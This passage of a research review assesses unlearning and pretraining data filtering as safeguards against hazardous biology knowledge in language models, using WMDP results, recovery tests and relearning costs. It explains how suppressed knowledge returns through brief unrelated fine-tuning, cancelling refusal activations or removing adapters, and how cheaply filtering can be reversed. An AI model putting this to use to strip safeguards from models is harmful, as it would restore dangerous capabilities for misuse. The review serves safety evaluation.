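Deeb and Roger's experiment avoids this problem by retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others. Suppose a model appears to have forgotten everything about honeybees. A researcher could retrain it on how long each kind of bee takes to develop, then ask about hive temperature and the meaning of the waggle dance. Because the training is about bees, it should affect whatever mechanism suppresses bee facts. But development times don't reveal the temperature of a hive, so a correct answer about temperature must come from what the model already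 knew.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods in this way and found a large recovery, which Łucki and colleagues cite in support of their own result. Łucki and colleagues used text with little information about the subject, while Deeb and Roger used informative text about different facts. It is more likely that unlearning had mostly suppressed the facts in both cases than that each experiment had a separate flaw.

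The method depends on the two groups of facts being independent. Dates and similar details are easy to separate, but expert knowledge is not, because someone who relearns how one family of viruses copies itself can work out a good deal about a related family. A researcher using WMDP would have to check the questions for such links before treating recovered answers as evidence that knowledge had survived.

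### Newer unlearning methods

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports an independent test of six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. The methods included RMU, NPO and a variant of each that uses a technique called ILU. The author did the work in a project sprint run by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, and trained all six versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is further from biology than the text Łucki and colleagues used. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

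| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after mathematics training | MMLU after unlearning | MMLU after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

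The RMU model regained 92% of its lost points, the same share as in Łucki and colleagues' experiment. This is good confirmation of the earlier finding because the model and the training subject were both different. The ILU-RMU model regained 61%, so the newer technique may have made the loss harder to reverse, but it did not remove all of the knowledge.

The author sets GradDiff aside because its MMLU score rose as much as its biology score, which suggested that the whole model had become more capable. The equal rise is a good reason not to call the result a specific recovery of biology. But school mathematics problems don't teach biology or most of the other subjects in MMLU, so it is more likely that GradDiff had disabled the model in general and that much of its knowledge, hazardous and harmless, had survived.

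IDK-AP was the most resistant to attempts to recover the hazardous knowledge. It scored 40.4% after the mathematics training and 42.1% in a second test, which cancelled a pattern of activations. Both scores are close to what a model without the knowledge might get, so the method may have removed it, or both tests may have been too weak to recover it. Results can depend heavily on the test. RMU regained 92% of its lost points after the mathematics training but only 57% with the activation pattern cancelled. Even if IDK-AP did remove hazardous biology knowledge, it left a model that was less capable and less safe in other ways. The IDK-AP checkpoint scored about 15 points lower than RMU on MMLU and refused none of a set of harmful requests, of which the original model had refused 98%.

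A further test checked whether refusal caused the drop in scores. Cancelling the activation pattern behind refusals in the ILU-RMU version cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero. Its WMDP-Bio score did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Unlearning and refusal therefore seem to work through separate mechanisms in that model. A developer who makes a helpful-only version by undoing refusals cannot expect that to restore unlearned knowledge. Results for the other five versions were unclear, in some cases because their output was too incoherent to measure refusals.

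The author also read some of the models' written answers to questions that had changed from wrong to right when the activation pattern was cancelled. Only 40% of the RMU answers and 47% of the ILU-RMU answers gave reasoning that supported the chosen letter, while the rest contradicted themselves or gave no support. Even among answers that had been right all along, only about 60% were supported, so part of the problem lay in the damaged checkpoints and not in the recovery. The samples were small. Łucki and colleagues noticed something similar in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which could hold a conversation again with the right text in the prompt but often gave wrong answers with too much confidence. A recovered multiple-choice score shows that information survived, but not that the model can explain or use it as well as it once did.

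No such independent test is available here for the strongest recent claims. Easley and Farquhar report that their method, Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA), achieves "optimal forgetting" on WMDP-Cyber with almost no loss on harmless computing questions. LIRA uses a classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an instruction belongs to the subject being unlearned. Training changes the earlier layers until the classifier can no longer distinguish these instructions from others. Afterwards, the model's internal state on a hazardous question looks almost the same as on an ordinary one.

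This intervention is more precise than RMU's random noise, and the model should still write sensible text. But the later layers could retain the facts and never receive a recognisable request for them. Easley and Farquhar describe the problem as the harmful expression of knowledge. Their 37% score on WMDP-Cyber is equally consistent with a model that has lost the dangerous material and one that can no longer interpret the questions. Łucki and colleagues did not examine LIRA, and the Llama-3 test did not include it.

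For some methods the design already settles whether the facts are still there. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, claim better unlearning on WMDP than existing methods achieve. Their method, UUE, leaves the original weights alone and inserts small extra components, called adapters, after parts of selected layers. Each adapter multiplies the activations h by a matrix U:

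a = U·h

U starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. UUE then alters U to move activations on hazardous text away from those that would make the original answer more likely. It confines the change as far as possible to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, which limits the damage to other subjects. According to the paper, removing the adapter restores the layer's original computation. That makes the method cheap and reversible for a company that hosts its own model. But anyone who downloads the model with its adapters separate can remove them and fully restore the hazardous knowledge.

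The system in *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. It summarises the material to forget as written rules, then refuses any question that matches one. On Qwen3-14B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it refused 93% to 97% of WMDP questions in each subject, but only about 3% of MMLU questions. Pan and Wang call this unlearning, though they also observe that methods that change the weights often suppress knowledge without removing it. Łucki and colleagues excluded an earlier system of this type, ECO, from their experiment because it filters requests and leaves the weights unchanged, even though it had the best published results on WMDP.

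## Comparing with models that were never taught the material

An unlearned model may score 30% on WMDP-Bio, or regain its old score after a few hundred steps of further training. These results are hard to judge without comparing them with those of a model that never saw the hazardous documents during pretraining. That model's score shows how well a model does without the knowledge, and training it on the subject shows how much training it takes to learn the material from scratch.

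Few researchers can make such a model, because they have to repeat pretraining for every version of the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs under a computing contract worth $476,000. Stella Biderman, a member of the team, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that such work is rare in public research because of the cost and time involved.

### How the filtered models were made

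O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were English web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half a mix of instruction examples, academic papers and reference articles. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens. For the models trained on filtered data, the researchers repeated a little of that data to reach the total.

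Both filters flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 of the papers that Li and colleagues collected for unlearning. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which took out about 35 million documents (8.42%) from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents and kept about half of them, so it removed only 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for a training run.

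On a labeled test set, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents. But when the test set included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The researchers preferred flagging harmless text to letting hazardous text through.

### What absent knowledge looks like on the test

O'Brien and colleagues tried every combination of the two filters and tested each model on the robust subset, which leaves out the questions most open to guessing from the options, and on the cloze subset, which hides the options:

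| Main stage of training | Final stage | Robust subset | Cloze subset | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Word list | Word list (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
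| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

On the cloze subset, all four filtered models scored at about chance. On the robust subset they scored roughly ten points above chance, probably because a model can partly work out some of those questions from the options or from ordinary biology. An evaluator who expected a model that was never taught the material to score 25% on the robust subset would wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

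The strong filter lowered the robust subset score by 66 questions, a little over three standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Its effect on the cloze subset is about six standard errors. However, each row comes from a single training run, and changing the training text can also move scores for unrelated reasons. For example, the weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one at predicting the last word of a passage, a task unrelated to virology. Still, all four filtered models lost six to nine points on the robust subset and ten to twelve on the cloze subset, so chance variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation.

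Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the gap either. Practice with them raised the robust scores of both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model by two points, and the weakly filtered model stayed almost ten points behind.

Filtering did little damage to general test scores. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the average of the four tests by half a point, and the weak filter caused no measurable drop.

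These scores come from a fairly weak model that was never taught the material. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio set, and that version scored about 43% on the robust subset, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 65%. A stronger model that had never seen the hazardous documents might do better than 35%, because it would know more ordinary biology and be better at eliminating wrong options. The 35% figure is therefore a rough guide for models of similar strength and probably too low for current ones.

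### How the filtered models responded to further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They used Li and colleagues' full collection of 24,453 papers, which includes the papers behind some of the WMDP questions. Training on those papers would spoil a recovery test, but here the researchers wanted to measure learning.

They trained for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, longer than any comparable experiment for which they could find published figures. They report that the filtered models resisted the training throughout, with more than ten times the resistance of the post-training safeguards they tested. The filtered models could still be taught. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 steps as the upper end of what it takes to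 recover the lost performance, and estimate that a run of that length costs less than $100 in computing time.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing time is a weak barrier, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get, particularly for material more dangerous than WMDP's. Maiwald and colleagues similarly assume in their estimate that a suitable dataset already exists. The protection that filtering gives an open-weight model therefore depends largely on how hard the removed material is to find and assemble.

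The post-training safeguard in the comparison was circuit breaking, which adds small trained components to a finished model. These components push the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one, while leaving its activations on ordinary text unchanged. A variant also trains the model to withstand internal disturbances designed to bring the knowledge back. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well, with slightly lower multiple-choice scores for circuit breaking and slightly lower cloze scores for filtering.

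The two kinds of model differed once the researchers trained them on Wikipedia text, which should teach almost none of the tested biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is the study's clearest result for distinguishing knowledge that a model has but does not show from knowledge that it lacks. Łucki and colleagues similarly undid unlearning by training on ten unrelated examples, but such training cannot recover facts that a model never learned.

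### Using an ignorant model to check a recovery test

Researchers can also use a filtered model to check whether a recovery test teaches hazardous facts instead of recovering them. A filtered model has little hazardous knowledge to recover, so its score should not rise by much unless the test teaches it new facts. The Wikipedia training did not raise the filtered model's score by much.

In another test, O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that would make a model answer a set of held-out questions correctly, then applied the same changes to the rest of the exam. The changes were surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but did little to their cloze scores. They suspect that the changes improved the models' general tactics for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, an evaluator who used this method on an unlearned model could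 mistake better guessing for recovered knowledge.

They saw a similar effect when they tried to strengthen the filter with misinformation. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false details and mixed the results into the final stage of training. They expected scores to fall further, but scores rose on many of their tests. False statements cannot teach correct answers, so the researchers think text that resembled biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A rise of a few points after further training is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless the cloze score rises too.

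### Measuring the distance from ignorance

With a never-taught model available, researchers can express the result of unlearning as a ratio:

relearning ratio = T(unlearned) / T(never taught)

Each T is how much training on the missing subject a model needs to match an ordinary model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the unlearned model had kept most of the knowledge, while a ratio near 1 means that it needed about as much training as a model that had never seen the material.

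Rathi and Radford (2026) provide the figures for such a calculation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to measure. One filter removed whole medical documents, and a finer one removed only the medical words and phrases in each document.

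They measured the effect by asking how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, document filtering gave about a 30-fold slowdown, meaning an ordinary model could do as well with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing words and phrases gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The researchers also applied the unlearning method RMU to models trained on the unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed about two-thirds as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the ordinary model as the document-filtered model did, and about one-thirteenth as many as the model trained without medical words and phrases. The same unlearned model therefore has a relearning ratio of about 0.67 in the first comparison and 0.08 in the second.

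The likely reason for this gap is that document filtering leaves a good deal of medicine in the training data. A news story or a history book can contain a few medical sentences without counting as a medical document, and a model learns from those sentences. The document-filtered model had therefore already learned some medicine, so it learned more quickly when trained on the subject, which made RMU look better by comparison. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents, so their models may have learned some of the tested material too, although their near-chance cloze scores suggest that they learned little of it.

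The result also depends on how success is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for models of up to about one billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is about 0.0005% of its pretraining text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of their model's pretraining text.

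The experiments set different targets, so these results need not contradict each other. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to pass an exam. Small models also learn little medicine even without filtering, so a filtered model can easily match an unfiltered one. The low figure is a good reason not to assume that every filter is durable, but it does not show that O'Brien and colleagues' models could have learned the answers to WMDP questions as quickly.

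Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment shows how much a method designed to slow later training can distort the relearning ratio. During pretraining, they periodically updated the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone, which had never seen the documents. Its relearning ratio would therefore be about 20.

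### Filtering combined with other safeguards

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed to use it, because the method disrupts how a model processes any hazardous text, including text in the prompt.

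Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model gave the broadest protection. The combined models resisted prompts with solved examples and changes to the activations better than models that were only filtered, and the two performed similarly on most other tests. None of the models, including the combined ones, withstood further training on hazardous papers when the prompt also contained an abstract.

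The researchers note that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model, which limits the added danger. This applies to a single passage that states the answer, but less so if the model can search for many papers and explain how they fit together. A score from a model with web access is also a poor measure of what filtering removed from the weights.

Filtering may also affect how a model responds to later refusal training. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models the same training to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

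### What developers have reported

Several large developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had stated precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result.

Anthropic published a measured effect in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with those documents and one without. At what they call a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, measured from the 25% that guessing would give:

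(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter achieved a 46% reduction on the full WMDP-Bio set, lowering the score from 52.79% to 39.91%. The Anthropic figure is less certain than it looks, because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance. The published margin of 0.4 points on each score is also only about half the standard error from the choice of questions, even if the researchers used all 3,668 questions. The Anthropic researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose at this setting, and they left testing resistance to further training for later work.

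Their experiments also show that it is hard to choose a filter in advance. The classifier that did best on labeled examples needed too much compute to run on all the data, so they used it to double-check documents flagged by a less compute-intensive one. This two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score and worked less well than the flagging classifier alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the labeled examples, which language models wrote, were too different from real web documents.

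OpenAI has disclosed less. According to the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, as quoted by Fortune, the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on WMDP-Bio and 73.3% on WMDP-Chem, close to Llama 4 Maverick's 86.4% and 76.5%. The model may have scored this well despite the filter because OpenAI aimed at more dangerous material than the benchmark contains, or because the model worked out answers that were not in its training data. Measuring the filter's effect would require an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

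### Missed documents and inferred knowledge

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists several obstacles to using it on very large datasets. Filters are expensive and make mistakes, web text comes in many languages, and whether a document is harmful can depend on its context. O'Brien and colleagues used English web pages, so their results provide little evidence of how well a word list would work on other languages.

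The documents a filter misses could matter more as models improve. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labeling errors made an accurate filter much less effective. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English web pages. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few missed documents, or infer the missing facts from ordinary science. A developer can set the filter to remove more borderline text, but the model then loses some harmless knowledge too.

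So far, filtering has been more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford saw this up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend up to 5 billion. This is because extra size improves an unfiltered model more on the removed subject than it improves a filtered one. Rathi and Radford note that the trend could reverse in larger models and call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

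Filtering looks less effective in models trained on biological sequences than in models trained on ordinary text. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that the genome model Evo 2 regained filtered abilities after 50 steps of further training. They also report that its activations held useful information about viruses before that training, although its predictions were too weak for reliable misuse. Maiwald and colleagues reversed the filtering of protein models for at most about $80. Such models can learn general patterns from related sequences, so a filtered subject may be easier to reconstruct than the separate facts in an exam.

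Chemistry and cybersecurity have the least evidence. O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology, the 2026 language-model experiments described here used medicine, and Anthropic gave one WMDP score for all the weapons-related subjects. Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to filter, because documents that explain how to defend a computer often also explain how to attack it. A model trained without them would probably lose much of its ordinary programming and security knowledge, so its WMDP-Cyber score would be a poor estimate of how a model lacking only the dangerous knowledge would score.
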